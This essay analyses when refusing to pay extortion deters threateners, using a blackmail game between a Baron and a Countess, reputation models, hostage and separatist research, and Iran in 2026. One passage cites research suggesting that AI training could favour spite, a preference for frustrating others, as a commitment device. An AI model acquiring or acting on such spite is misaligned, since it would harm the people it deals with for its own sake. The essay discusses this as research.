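In the cases so far, the Baron would lose something by exposing the Countess, which gave him a reason to leave a known refuser alone. That reason disappears if he gains enough from the harm itself, perhaps because he enjoys her disgrace or a newspaper has offered him money for the letters. If this gain is G, exposing a refuser leaves him with G − K, so refusal can deter him only while G is below K.

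The table gives the Baron's payoffs for three values of G, with K at 100 and C at 10 as usual.

| What happens | G = 0 | G = 50 | G = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses, he reveals | −100 | −50 | 50 |
| She refuses, he stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She pays, he reveals | −90 | −40 | 60 |
| She pays, he stays silent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With G at 50, the threatener still loses 50 by exposing a refuser, so he leaves her alone if he foresees the refusal. His position is the same as that of a Baron with a K of 50. If he can't tell what she will do, he gains on average from a committed threat when he puts the chance of refusal below 1 in 6, instead of 1 in 11.

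With G at 150, he reveals the affair whatever she does. He doesn't need a commitment, and a payment of 10 won't keep him quiet, because he would gain another 50 by taking the money and talking anyway. An enforceable contract might keep him quiet. He would accept any sum above 50, and she would be better off paying any sum below 100. At a price of 60, he gets 60 instead of 50 and she loses 60 instead of 100. This is closer to a trade than to extortion, since it fails Armstrong's condition that carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than backing down. A policy of refusing threats doesn't forbid it. (If G were above 200, he would want more than 100 for his silence and they couldn't agree on a price.)

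The Countess can't see G, so a Baron who would gain nothing from exposing her has an incentive to falsely claim that a newspaper has offered him 150, and then ask her for 60.

### Would conceding prevent the harm?

Some threateners whom refusal can't deter would stop if the target paid, and others wouldn't. It depends on why they want to do the harm.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating other people's preferences, at least under some conditions. If the Baron simply likes to see the Countess suffer, and likes it more than he minds his own losses, paying him is useless because he will take the money and still expose her.

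A vengeful Baron wants to hurt her only if she refuses him, so paying does protect her. A known policy of refusal may also protect her, if he understands his own temper. Suppose a refusal would feel to him like a loss of 150, and exposing her would remove that feeling but leave him 100 worse off. Once she refuses, he prefers exposing her (−100) to doing nothing (−150), so his threat is credible. But he would be at 0 if he never made the threat, so he won't make it if he expects her to refuse.

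Paying a fanatic can be worse than refusing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and will use any means. It argues that their threats are easier to believe than their promises, since they think their enemies deserve punishment anyway. Suppose the Countess thinks a fanatical Baron would expose her with probability 90% if she refused and 85% if she paid. She then loses 90 on average by refusing and 95 by paying, because paying reduces the risk too little to justify the payment. Some fanatics also welcome conflict, in which case K may not be a cost.

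The essay includes a survey that gives some idea of how many people value harm for its own sake. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed with all three of the following in separate questions: that humans should build a hell to torment the wicked eternally if there wasn't one already, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing, so the survey at most suggests that G is above zero for many people and can't show that it is above K.

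A threatener may also have an ordinary interest in carrying out the threatened act. A state that fears its neighbor's missiles gains something by bombing them, whether or not the neighbor has refused a demand. Conceding usually does prevent the harm in such cases, if the target concedes what the threatener cares about. Removing the missiles takes away the reason to bomb them, but paying money might not.

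Internal politics can have a similar effect, because the person who decides to carry out a threat may not be the one who suffers for it. The essay on fanaticism lists this among the usual causes of war, especially in autocracies, where leaders may bear none of the harm. Suppose a country would lose 100 in a war, but its ruler would personally lose only 20 and would gain 30 in popularity by looking tough. The ruler would gain 10 overall from a war that the country as a whole would be deterred from fighting. Conceding may prevent the war if the ruler can present the concession as a victory, but it won't help if the popularity comes from fighting.

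Some threateners never consider how the target will respond. They may be drunk or furious, or assume that everyone pays. Like the Barons who bind themselves without looking, they will threaten even someone who always refuses, and paying them will probably work. But a threatener who can't forecast may still learn, and may come back because he got paid last time. If he would come back more than nine times, the target loses more by paying than by letting him publish once.

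### Hostages and the pledge not to negotiate

Terrorist groups often want publicity as well as concessions. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating over hostages. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection. The more it spends, the more likely an attack is to fail before the group takes any hostages. The group then estimates its chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions, and attacks if it expects to gain. The game can end in no attack, a failed attack, hostages followed by concessions, or hostages followed by a refusal.

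An example with invented numbers shows how protection and refusal work together. Suppose a group loses 50 if its attack fails, gains 100 if it wins concessions, and loses 20 if a standoff ends without them. If 40% of attempts fail, attacking a government that is certain to refuse gives the group −32 on average, so it doesn't attack. It does attack if it thinks the government is more than about 44% likely to concede. If the government spends enough on protection to make 70% of attempts fail, the group doesn't attack even when it is sure that the government would concede.

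Suppose the group values martyrdom and publicity, so that a failed attack is worth 10 to it and a standoff without concessions is worth 30. If 40% of its attacks fail, it gains 22 on average by attacking a government that never concedes. Sandler and Arce call a group "fanatical" if it gains even when its mission fails. *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages* (Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr, 1997) notes that publicity or martyrdom could explain attacks however the government reacts, so a pledge not to concede won't necessarily prevent them. Giving in might free the hostages, but the group would already have its publicity and a reason to attack again.

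A group can be fanatical in this sense and still calculate. Sandler and Arce point out that terrorists respond predictably to obstacles. For example, when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people. Protective measures may therefore still influence a group even when a pledge to refuse its demands can't.

According to Sandler and Arce, Lapan and Sandler show that the pledge's effectiveness depends on four conditions:

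1. The group believes the pledge.
2. Neither side lacks relevant information.
3. The group gains only from winning concessions.
4. The government spends enough on protection to rule out a successful seizure.

They consider all four doubtful in practice. The fourth also seems stronger than a pledge should need to work. If a group gains only from concessions and is certain not to get any, it has no reason to attack even when it could easily seize hostages.

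The first two conditions are connected, because a government doesn't know how much it will lose by refusing until it learns who the hostages are. Lapan and Sandler also study a version with several periods, where conceding damages the government's reputation. If that damage is equivalent to a loss of 200, the government will refuse when it values the hostages at 100 but concede when it values them at 300. A group that understands this will look for more valuable hostages. Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that wavered. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985–86, and Israel was prepared to release prisoners in exchange for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. They conclude that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty to stop itself from breaking its word.

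### The dilemma of exceptions

If a Baron is so enraged that refusal can't deter him from exposing the Countess, but he really would go away for 10, paying him saves her 90. But once people know that she makes an exception for threateners like him, other Barons have a reason to become enraged, or at least to look it.

A calm Baron risks little by imitating rage. He collects 10 if he fools her, and if she refuses he can quietly drop the matter. Sandler and Arce describe the same temptation in a model of a government that faces a terrorist group without knowing whether its members are moderates or hardliners. The government can make a small offer, which only moderates would accept, or a large one, which both would accept. Moderates therefore have a reason to pose as hardliners to get the large offer.

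Suppose moderates want 20 and hardliners want 60. Peace with moderates is worth 30 to the government, and peace with hardliners is worth 50. If hardliners reject an offer, each side loses 30 in the violence that follows. By Sandler and Arce's formula, the government does better with the small offer if it thinks the chance of facing hardliners is below two-thirds. The small offer satisfies moderates but leaves the government fighting hardliners. The large offer avoids the violence but gives moderates three times what they would have accepted.

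Becoming spiteful is riskier than pretending to be, because a Baron who has changed himself will carry out his threats against targets who make no exceptions. If he can't tell targets apart, and judges by the values he had before the change, it is worthwhile only if more than 10 in 11 of them would give in to him. One Countess's exception hardly affects that calculation, but a custom of giving in to angry people might. If he can recognize the targets who make exceptions, he can threaten only them, and even a few would make the change worthwhile.

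Agents might become spiteful without anyone choosing it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that the training of AI systems might favor spite because it is a valuable commitment device. The paper also considers the risk that competitors will offer worse deals to an AI system they see as less spiteful. It says this effect is likely to be small, since other agents may not know enough about a system's preferences to react to them. If that is right, an agent gains little by being spiteful, and exceptions for spiteful threateners may do less damage than the argument suggests.

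### Asking how the threatener came to be that way

The reader of *The Blackmail Equation* who asked why the Countess couldn't have committed herself first also proposed a limit on the exception. She would give in only to blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain never to pay, and who hadn't made themselves that way because of the exception. The reader summarized the rule as being open to blackmail only by irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made irrational.

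These two versions can give different results. Suppose a sect raised the Baron to hate countesses for religious reasons unrelated to money. The longer version lets the Countess pay him, since he would have turned out the same without her exception. The shorter version doesn't, because the sect shaped him deliberately.

Both versions also miss threateners whom nobody modified. Suppose bad-tempered barons have always extracted more money than calm ones, and so have raised more heirs, who inherit their tempers. Under either version the Countess should pay, even though bad tempers are common only because people have paid. She would do better to ask whether the Baron would have this temper if targets like her never gave in. She would ask much the same about a boulder that might be a disguised extorter, and her answer would be just as uncertain. Human anger probably has several origins, and it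 is hard to see how anyone could work out how much of a particular man's temper exists because it gets results.

She may not need to be very good at detecting this, however. Suppose a calculating Baron makes himself truly vengeful, and she refuses whenever she recognizes what he has done. Judged by his original values, he gains 10 if he fools her and loses 100 if he doesn't, so the change is a bad bet if she would detect it more than 1 time in 11. With K at 1, she would have to detect it more than 10 times in 11. The rule is therefore most useful where threateners lose a lot by carrying out their threats. It doesn't deter Barons who only pretend to be vengeful, since they lose nothing when she sees through them. And if she mistakes a naturally vengeful Baron for one who made himself that way, she loses 100 instead of 10.

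### Is Iran an example?

*Iran and FDT* calls Iran the closest real-world example of a state that follows the advice never to give in, and argues that its position is much worse than it could have been. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iranian state outlet Press TV reports in *Ghalibaf says no negotiations with US until Iran's ‘seven conditions’ met* (2026) that the war lasted 40 days and that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June that provided for a ceasefire and 60 days of further talks. The talks then stalled, and in November President Trump threatened new strikes after the New Year if there was no agreement. Iran's chief negotiator replied that Iran wouldn't negotiate until Washington met seven conditions. According to the Associated Press' *No talks with US until conditions met* (2026), Iranian state media say these include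 lifting sanctions and ending the US naval blockade.

*Iran and FDT* gives three possible reasons why Iran's reputation for refusing didn't prevent the attack. The first is that the White House isn't a single calculating opponent. Administrations change every four or eight years, and each new one may convince itself that Iran will fold, in which case the prospect of refusal can't deter it. The Washington Examiner's *Why it’s so hard to nail down a real nuclear agreement* (2026) described something similar in April, when Trump kept expecting Iran's surviving leaders to capitulate and they kept surprising him.

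The essay also argues that Iran's rulers refuse because submitting to the United States could destroy them at home, not because they chose refusal as a way to deter threats. Goudsouzian and al-Marashi (2026) made this case just before the war in *For Iran's Regime, Better to Take a Beating than Capitulate*. They compared Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to Saddam Hussein, who stayed in Kuwait in 1991 because retreating under an ultimatum might have provoked a coup. Airstrikes killed Khamenei early in the war, so defiance wasn't safer for him, but the Islamic Republic survived. The motive may not matter for deterrence, since a government that can't concede is as unprofitable to extort as one that has decided not to, provided that its opponents know this. But the essay argues that Iran's stubbornness looks irrational, which makes Iran seem more dangerous and encourages outsiders to interfere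 in its politics.

The third reason is that this isn't pure extortion. Iran's adversaries have real interests in its nuclear program and its allied militias, and by bombing nuclear sites they get part of what they demanded. G is therefore well above zero, and may be above K. The essay argues that in such a conflict, selective concessions can be better for both sides than mutual refusal. It also argues that Iran would have done better to hire lobbyists and appear harmless until it was strong, as China did under Deng Xiaoping, but it offers no evidence that the United States would have left Iran alone if it had done so.

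In *Goliath's Curse* (19FortyFive, 2026), foreign policy analyst Albert Wolf defends Iran's refusal of US demands as rational. The United States wanted Iran to stop all uranium enrichment and hand over 970 pounds of enriched uranium, which Wolf calls Iran's last meaningful deterrent. If Iran complied, its enemies could make further demands at less risk to themselves. Similarly, suppose the Baron asked for the Countess's copies of his compromising letters instead of money. If K is 100 only because she could use the letters to ruin him in return, handing them over would lower K and make his next threat more profitable.

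Wolf supports this with Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, which all gave up weapons or weapons programs and were later attacked or had their governments overthrown with foreign backing. He contrasts the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union absorbed without a fight, with Finland, which fought in 1939 and kept its independence. These cases show that concessions can invite worse treatment, but Wolf doesn't say how often they do.

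Vague demands also weaken the case for conceding. In August, an analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said sanctions fail as coercion if nobody defines the change in behavior they are meant to produce. A target that can't tell what would end the punishment has little reason to think conceding would. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* also blames poorly matched aims, arguing that Washington moved from deterring Iran to trying to force changes on it, which increased the burden on the United States without securing compliance.

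Iran also makes threats. Wolf reports that it demanded tolls from ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In November, according to the Associated Press, its Revolutionary Guard said that three oil tankers had hit mines there because they broke its rules of passage. Each government can therefore claim to be the one refusing extortion. If both never give in, and each counts the other's demands as threats, they may reject a settlement that would benefit both.

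## Why are threats carried out against known refusers?

A Baron who would lose 100 by exposing the Countess, and gain nothing from her disgrace, would rather leave her alone if she is known to refuse and nobody is watching. But other Barons may want to see whether she pays, and his other targets may want to see whether he carries out his threats. He and the Countess might then each accept a loss now to change how others treat them later.

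### The chain-store paradox

Suppose that 20 Barons will deal with the Countess one after another. Each knows how she answered the earlier ones, and each commits himself to carrying out any threat he makes if she refuses. As usual, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. She therefore loses an extra 90 when she refuses, which she recovers if the refusal deters nine later Barons. Refusing the first one looks sensible, since there are 19 more to deter.

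The plan fails if everyone knows that she cares only about her own losses and that the twentieth Baron is the last. She will pay him, because there is no later Baron to deter. Her answer to the nineteenth can't change this, so she has no reason to refuse him either. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth, and so on back to the first. All 20 threaten her, and she pays 200 in total.

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a store that faces a series of local competitors. It can either start a costly price war with each competitor or tolerate them. Backward induction implies that the store never fights, yet most people would expect it to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

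The paradox arises only if the last round is known and the Countess would rather pay than refuse each time. If another Baron might always follow, there is no final round from which to begin backward induction. If the Countess had bound herself never to pay, she would refuse the twentieth Baron as firmly as the first, but this would deter the Barons only if they knew about her commitment.

### A small chance that she means it

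Blackmailers don't have to be sure that the Countess would refuse. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Selten's competitors think there is a slight chance that the store actually prefers to fight. The Countess might likewise be a genuine refuser, who would find paying worse than exposure. An ordinary Countess would rather pay, but she can imitate a genuine refuser until the first time she gives in.

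Let δ be the probability that she is genuine, as the Barons see it at the start. Let *b* be C/(C + K), the chance of refusal at which a Baron breaks even on a threat. In Kreps and Wilson's basic case, when *n* Barons remain and she has never paid, the next one stays away as long as

δ > *b*ⁿ.

Because *b* is a fraction, *b*ⁿ shrinks quickly as *n* grows, so in a long series a very small doubt is enough.

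Kreps and Wilson often set *b* at 0.5. The extortion game has this value if each Baron demands 10 and would lose 10 by exposing the Countess. Suppose exposure costs her 15, and the Barons think there is a 1% chance that she is genuine. With seven Barons left, *b*ⁿ is about 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the next one stays away. With six left, it is about 1.6%, so the next one makes the first threat. If there were a thousand Barons to begin with, the first 994 would leave her alone. Even if the chance were only one in a thousand, the threats wouldn't begin until nine Barons remained.

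While many Barons remain, an ordinary Countess has so much to lose by giving in that she would refuse any of them, and they know it. Near the end she has less to protect and refuses only some of the time. The Baron seventh from the end would face a 64% chance of refusal, which is enough to deter him. The sixth from the end faces a 32% chance and threatens her. If she refuses, the remaining Barons raise their estimate that she is a genuine refuser from 1% to about 3%, since a genuine refuser always refuses and an ordinary Countess might have paid. If she pays, they know she was imitating a genuine refuser, and all of them threaten her.

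Kreps and Wilson admit that they made this reputation easy to destroy, which they think is much of why it is so valuable. If the Barons overlooked an occasional payment, paying would harm her reputation less and she would do it more often.

Kreps and Wilson's basic formula applies when deterring one Baron is worth more to the Countess than a refusal costs her, but in the running example a refusal costs her 90 and each deterred Baron saves her only 10. They say that the early rounds still look the same in such cases, though the end is more complicated. An ordinary Countess would certainly pay any of the last nine Barons, because refusing could save her at most 80, so those Barons threaten her. When at least 11 are left, she refuses often enough to keep them away. If there is a 1% chance that she is genuine, the overall chance of refusal is then at least 11%, which is more than the 1 in 11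 that a Baron will usually risk. Her reputation therefore protects her from all but the last nine or ten.

She also has to care enough about the future. If each demand matters to her less than 90% as much as the one before it, even deterring an endless series of Barons doesn't make up for what she loses by refusing once, so an ordinary Countess pays the first Baron who threatens her.

The doubt can also be about what the other Barons know. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with noticing that every Baron could know the Countess is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. She would still have a reason to refuse early threats to impress the others. But Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from such a model by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and game theory can't establish which doubt real extorters have.

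### Why early threateners test a refuser

In this model, nobody threatens the Countess early on, but people playing a similar game for money behave differently. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants at Princeton played as defenders or entrants. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants in turn, and each entrant could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. A third of defenders were "committed" and earned more by fighting a challenge than by backing down. The rest earned 160 points if they backed down, 70 if they fought and 300 if the entrant stayed away.

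An uncommitted defender therefore lost 90 points by fighting, the same as the Countess's extra loss from refusing. But the defender gained 140 points from each entrant who stayed away, compared with 10 for the Countess, so a reputation was far more valuable in the experiment than it is to her.

In theory, the first three of eight entrants should never challenge, and uncommitted defenders should always fight them if they do. In practice, the vast majority of first entrants challenged, and most uncommitted defenders gave in. In the game with four entrants, over 80% of first entrants challenged, compared with a prediction of about 36%. Defenders who had never backed down did deter many challenges from the third entrant onward, while those who had backed down attracted more. Some defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last round, when there was little left to protect.

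In Tingley and Walter's one-round version, uncommitted defenders fought just 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games seems to have been for reputation. But nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterward that they took the 160 points each time because it looked like the most money.

Defenders gave in often enough that the early entrants were right to challenge. Tingley and Walter suggest that some may also have wanted to narrow the gap between their own earnings and the defender's, or to learn the defender's type for the benefit of later entrants.

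An extorter who expects to come back has another reason to test a target. If the Baron can threaten the Countess only once, he must think the chance she will pay is above 10 in 11. But suppose her first answer will tell him her policy for good, and he can make 50 demands if she pays. He now risks 100 to find out whether he can collect 500, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that she pays is just above 1 in 6. An ordinary Countess could anticipate this and refuse him at first. Kreps and Wilson get the same result whether the store faces many competitors or one competitor many times.

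Still, someone who has only just started refusing should expect to be tested. Three tests would leave the Countess 270 worse off than if she had paid, and her reputation would have to deter 27 Barons to make up the loss.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

The Countess may also be uncertain about the Baron's motives. Suppose he has many secrets about her and can make a new threat every month, and she thinks he may be spiteful enough to gain more from exposing her than he loses by it. An ordinary Baron then has a reason to imitate a spiteful one, just as she has a reason to imitate a genuine refuser.

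Kreps and Wilson show that this leads to a war of attrition. The extorter keeps threatening and the target keeps refusing, and each round hurts them both. Each hopes that the other is ordinary and about to give up. At any moment, each is likely to hold out a little longer, although two ordinary players would have been better off settling on almost any terms at the start.

Their formula for who has the advantage translates neatly into extortion. Let *p* be the probability that the Countess is genuine and *r* the probability that the Baron is spiteful. If they play almost continuously, she has the advantage when

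*p*^((H − C)/K) > *r*.

An ordinary Baron may then give up at once, while an ordinary Countess holds out for a while. With the usual numbers, the exponent is 0.9, so the two sides are nearly even. If there is a 1% chance that he is spiteful, she needs only about a 0.6% chance of being genuine. But if he loses 1 instead of 100 by exposing her, the exponent is 90, and she needs about a 95% chance. So when an extorter loses little by carrying out a threat, a slight suspicion that he enjoys doing harm can outweigh near-certainty that the target will never pay.

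A struggle this long requires both sides to care about their reputations. If a different Baron came each month and never returned, no Baron would have much reason to hold out.

### Making an example of someone

A Baron with many targets is also in the chain store's position. Suppose he has made no commitment, approaches his targets one after another, and loses only 1 each time he exposes someone. If everyone knew that he cared only about money, the last target would refuse, because exposing her would gain him nothing. By backward induction, all the other targets would refuse too.

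Now suppose the targets think there is a 2% chance that he enjoys ruining people. In Kreps and Wilson's formula, *b* becomes the target's critical risk, C/H, which is 10%. Since 2% is more than 0.1², every target except the last one pays. If anyone refuses while at least two more targets remain, even an ordinary Baron exposes her, because people would stop paying him if he backed down once. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly conclude that a business can rationally attack an early competitor even when the attack itself loses money, because it deters the others.

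This Baron gives up only 1 for his reputation, which protects a series of payments of 10, while the Countess gives up 90 for hers, to avoid making those payments. He may threaten her even though he knows she will refuse, because exposing her will show everyone else that he carries out his threats.

Armstrong calls this "communal blackmail" in *Blackmail, continued* and illustrates it with American plea bargaining. A prosecutor brings a long list of charges that could carry an enormous sentence, then offers the accused a much lighter one for pleading guilty. For the threat to work, prosecutors must occasionally try someone who rejects the offer and win a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that he never accepts such offers isn't immune, because his refusal gives prosecutors someone to make an example of.

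Prosecutors' threats may not really be blackmail, and one commenter objected that prosecutors are using valid laws. But the incentives are similar, because a prosecutor who gives in to one stubborn defendant will face more of them.

Armstrong says that if all defendants were updateless and thought alike, they would all refuse and prosecutors would stop making the threats. Refusers could also be safe if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind. Payers would then know that a refuser's punishment had no bearing on their own best choice, so punishing her would not influence them. Since neither condition holds, Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

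### How many targets have to refuse?

Commenters on the post discussed when refusers could protect themselves by acting together. One said that 10 refusers among 1,000 payers would still be vulnerable. The number of refusers needed for protection depends on how many of them the extorter has to punish.

Suppose a Baron threatens 1,000 people, of whom 100 always refuse. If he exposed all 100 at a cost of 100 each, he would lose 10,000 and collect 9,000 from the others, so he would do better not to threaten anyone. But the others will pay as long as they think a refuser's chance of exposure is above 10%. If he exposes 11 refusers at random and everyone sees him do it, he loses 1,100 and still collects the 9,000.

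If a blackmailer exposes every refuser, he stops making a profit once refusers are more than C/(C + K) of his targets. If he exposes only as many refusers as he needs to keep the other targets paying, he stops making a profit once refusers are more than H/(H + K) of his targets.

| Baron's cost of exposing someone | Refusers needed if he exposes them all | Refusers needed if he exposes just over a tenth |
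|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 99% |

Against an extorter who chooses his examples at random, a refuser loses 11 on average, only slightly more than a payer. But an extorter with many targets may prefer to expose a well-known refuser, even though her publicity would deter a Baron with only one target. If the Countess has told the whole country that she never pays, exposing her will reach a larger audience than exposing an unknown refuser, so her own risk may be close to 100%.

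Refusal could work with fewer refusers if they could prove who they were. The Baron could then leave them alone and continue to threaten everyone else. One commenter pointed out that the payers would also have to understand that he is sparing the Countess because she is a genuine refuser, and that he wouldn't spare them. Otherwise, sparing her would encourage them to refuse. The proof also has to be hard to fake, or the payers would all claim to be refusers.

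Another commenter compared the typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everyone, seeks reasonable convictions for those who plead guilty, and seeks the harshest punishment for the rest. A few defendants signaling that they will refuse wouldn't change what such a script does. Others replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, so it could change if it stopped working. One commenter estimated that around 90% of cases end in plea bargains and said the courts couldn't cope if most of those defendants demanded a trial. In effect, K rises as more people refuse. But each defendant does better by taking the deal while the others hold out, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter remembered an attempt to organize defendants in one district but not how it had turned out.

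Targets might do better to pool their money and reward whoever would lose the least by refusing, as another commenter proposed. A legal ban on payments is a different way to make many targets refuse at once.

Someone who always refuses to give in to threats may still have trouble showing it. A doctor in Finland wrote that patients' relatives often threatened complaints and bad press to get what they wanted, such as a nursing home place for a healthy grandfather ahead of others. The doctor had never given in, and little had happened beyond some harmless badmouthing. In a couple of cases, though, the doctor did what the relatives demanded because it was medically right anyway, and worried that this looked like giving in.

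### Governments and separatists

Researchers have looked for these effects in conflicts between governments and separatist movements. The government is the target, because a movement may rebel if it is denied autonomy or independence. These conflicts aren't pure extortion, since a movement may have a just claim and may gain territory by fighting. But a government with many minorities has the same reason as the chain store to be tough with the first one that makes demands. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would be costly.

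In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) tested this idea with data on separatist movements from 1956 to 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had many ethnic groups that might make demands later, and if the land that might come into dispute was valuable.

The list of movements behind this result was incomplete. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, found 464 movements between 1945 and 2012, while Walter's source had 148 for a somewhat shorter period and overrepresented violent ones. When they replaced her data with theirs, the coefficient for the number of ethnic groups shrank from −0.10 to −0.04 under one coding rule and −0.01 under a stricter one, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the evidence doesn't support Walter's theory.

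Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, replied that the theory holds under narrower conditions. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013, and asked whether a group was more likely to rebel after its government had granted autonomy to another group. The risk rose only if the government had made the concession after fighting, and only for groups with neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. These groups' chance of starting a civil war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, but the effect had almost vanished after ten years.

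These findings are compatible, because Sambanis and colleagues studied when governments concede and Bormann and Savun studied what happens afterward. Governments might not be refusing strategically, even if conceding to violence does invite more of it. The contrast between wartime and peacetime concessions is less certain than the main result, because the peacetime estimate is very imprecise. If the contrast is real, it suggests that a target can grant reasonable requests without inviting threats, as long as people see that it didn't grant them because of threats. Bormann and Savun give the example of India, where Nehru's government granted language concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. When Indira Gandhi later negotiated with extremists, violent movements spread across the northeast.

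### Does anyone remember who backed down?

Some scholars of international relations doubt that states acquire reputations for resolve. The political scientist Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet–American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's actions from whether it had backed down before. They looked instead at its power and its interests in the current dispute. Jonathan Mercer argues that leaders who see an adversary back down attribute this to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down again. If Press and Mercer are right, the Countess's past refusals would do little to protect her, and a past payment would do little harm.

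Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) answers that Press looked for the evidence in the wrong place. Past behavior affects what people believe about a state's interests, so a leader who says "they don't care enough to fight" may be relying on reputation without mentioning it. Reputation should also matter most before a crisis, when leaders are deciding whom to challenge. Once a crisis has begun, they concentrate on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would make a deal instead of using force. A study of only the weeks after the invasion would have found no direct sign of that reasoning.

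In statistical tests, countries that had recently backed down were more likely to face new disputes, and countries that had stood firm were less likely to. The pattern held whether the challenger was a previous opponent or an outside observer, and it persisted after changes of leader, though it seemed to carry over less well between different kinds of issue. The data can't completely rule out that some hidden weakness both made countries back down and attracted challengers, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that past behavior doesn't matter.

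The Falklands War also shows how a reputation can harm a refuser. Argentina wrongly inferred that Britain would not fight, and both countries suffered as a result.

### Why strong threateners meet resistance

A powerful threatener may also misjudge how much a target stands to lose by giving in. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse: Coercive Threats and Asymmetric Power*, tries to explain why states usually threaten much weaker opponents and yet often fail. A weak state that gives in loses what it concedes and also becomes a more attractive target for future challengers. The threatener could allow for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation, so they demand too much or offer too little. His main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939.

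Suppose that exposure would cost the Countess 100, and that paying the Baron would bring later demands worth 92. Paying him 10 would then cost her 102 in all, so she would refuse, though she would pay if he asked for 5. The Baron may know everything about the scandal and still have no idea how many other people are waiting to threaten her. If he puts the later demands at only 50, he thinks that 10 is a safe amount to ask for. He commits himself to the threat, she refuses, and he has to expose her.

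In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) later examined more than 200 coercive threats and found support for the idea that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. This fits the chain-store argument, in which the defender stops fighting near the end of the series of challenges. It also gives an extorter a reason to persuade the target that this demand will be the last.

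Threateners may not gain much by punishing refusers. According to a University of Virginia article, Sechser found that states that carry out their threats seem to gain little reputation from it and suffer considerable harm. One possible reason is that a threat also needs a believable promise of restraint, a point Schelling made about nuclear weapons. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. They support this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. They also cite a review of 15 prominent US attempts at coercion, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes.

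## Can laws, frozen assets and delegates make refusal credible?

If the Countess merely resolves never to pay, the Baron may expect her to change her mind. He has less reason to expect this if she would go to prison for paying. Schelling observes that a penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim if it is severe and certain enough. England once made it a grave offense to buy off pirates raiding the coast. Although this gave villagers another thing to fear, Schelling doesn't think the law was necessarily cruel, because pirates who knew about it had less reason to land.

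Outside constraints can make refusal credible by removing the means of paying, as when a court freezes a family's bank accounts. They can also make paying less attractive, through fines, prison sentences or limits on insurance. Or they can give the decision to someone the threat doesn't hurt, such as an agent or a ministry.

### Freezes and fines

During the Korean War, the US Treasury blocked Communist Chinese assets. Schelling repeats unofficial reports that it also knowingly blocked some non-Communists' assets, so that nobody could extort money from the owners by threatening their relatives in China. He points out that an owner who understood this might have lobbied for harsher penalties on moving his own money, or even tried to pass for a Communist sympathizer so that the Treasury would block his account.

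A fine leaves the Countess able to pay the Baron, so it has to be large to deter her. She would rather pay 10 than lose 100, and only an expected fine of more than 90 would change her mind. If prosecutors catch one payer in five, the fine itself must be above 450. The Baron can respond by asking for less. Schelling notes that if the Baron wants something he can't divide, he may offer to pay her fine. Suppose he wants a horse that is worth 60 to each of them, and the fine for handing it over is 50. She would lose 110 by giving in, which is more than the 100 she would lose by refusing, so she refuses. If he pays the fine, she loses only 60 and gives him the horse, and he still gains 10. A prison sentence would be harder for him to take on in her place.

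Insurance has the opposite effect to a fine. If an insurer covers 80% of any ransom, paying costs the Countess 2 instead of 10. A 2% chance of exposure is then enough to make her pay, rather than 10%.

Hardly any fine is large enough to stop parents from paying a ransom when their child's life is threatened, because most would pay both. A freeze on their assets doesn't depend on what they want. Schelling also mentions a more drastic law, which he calls perhaps impractical, that would require the immediate confinement of a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper has nobody to deal with.

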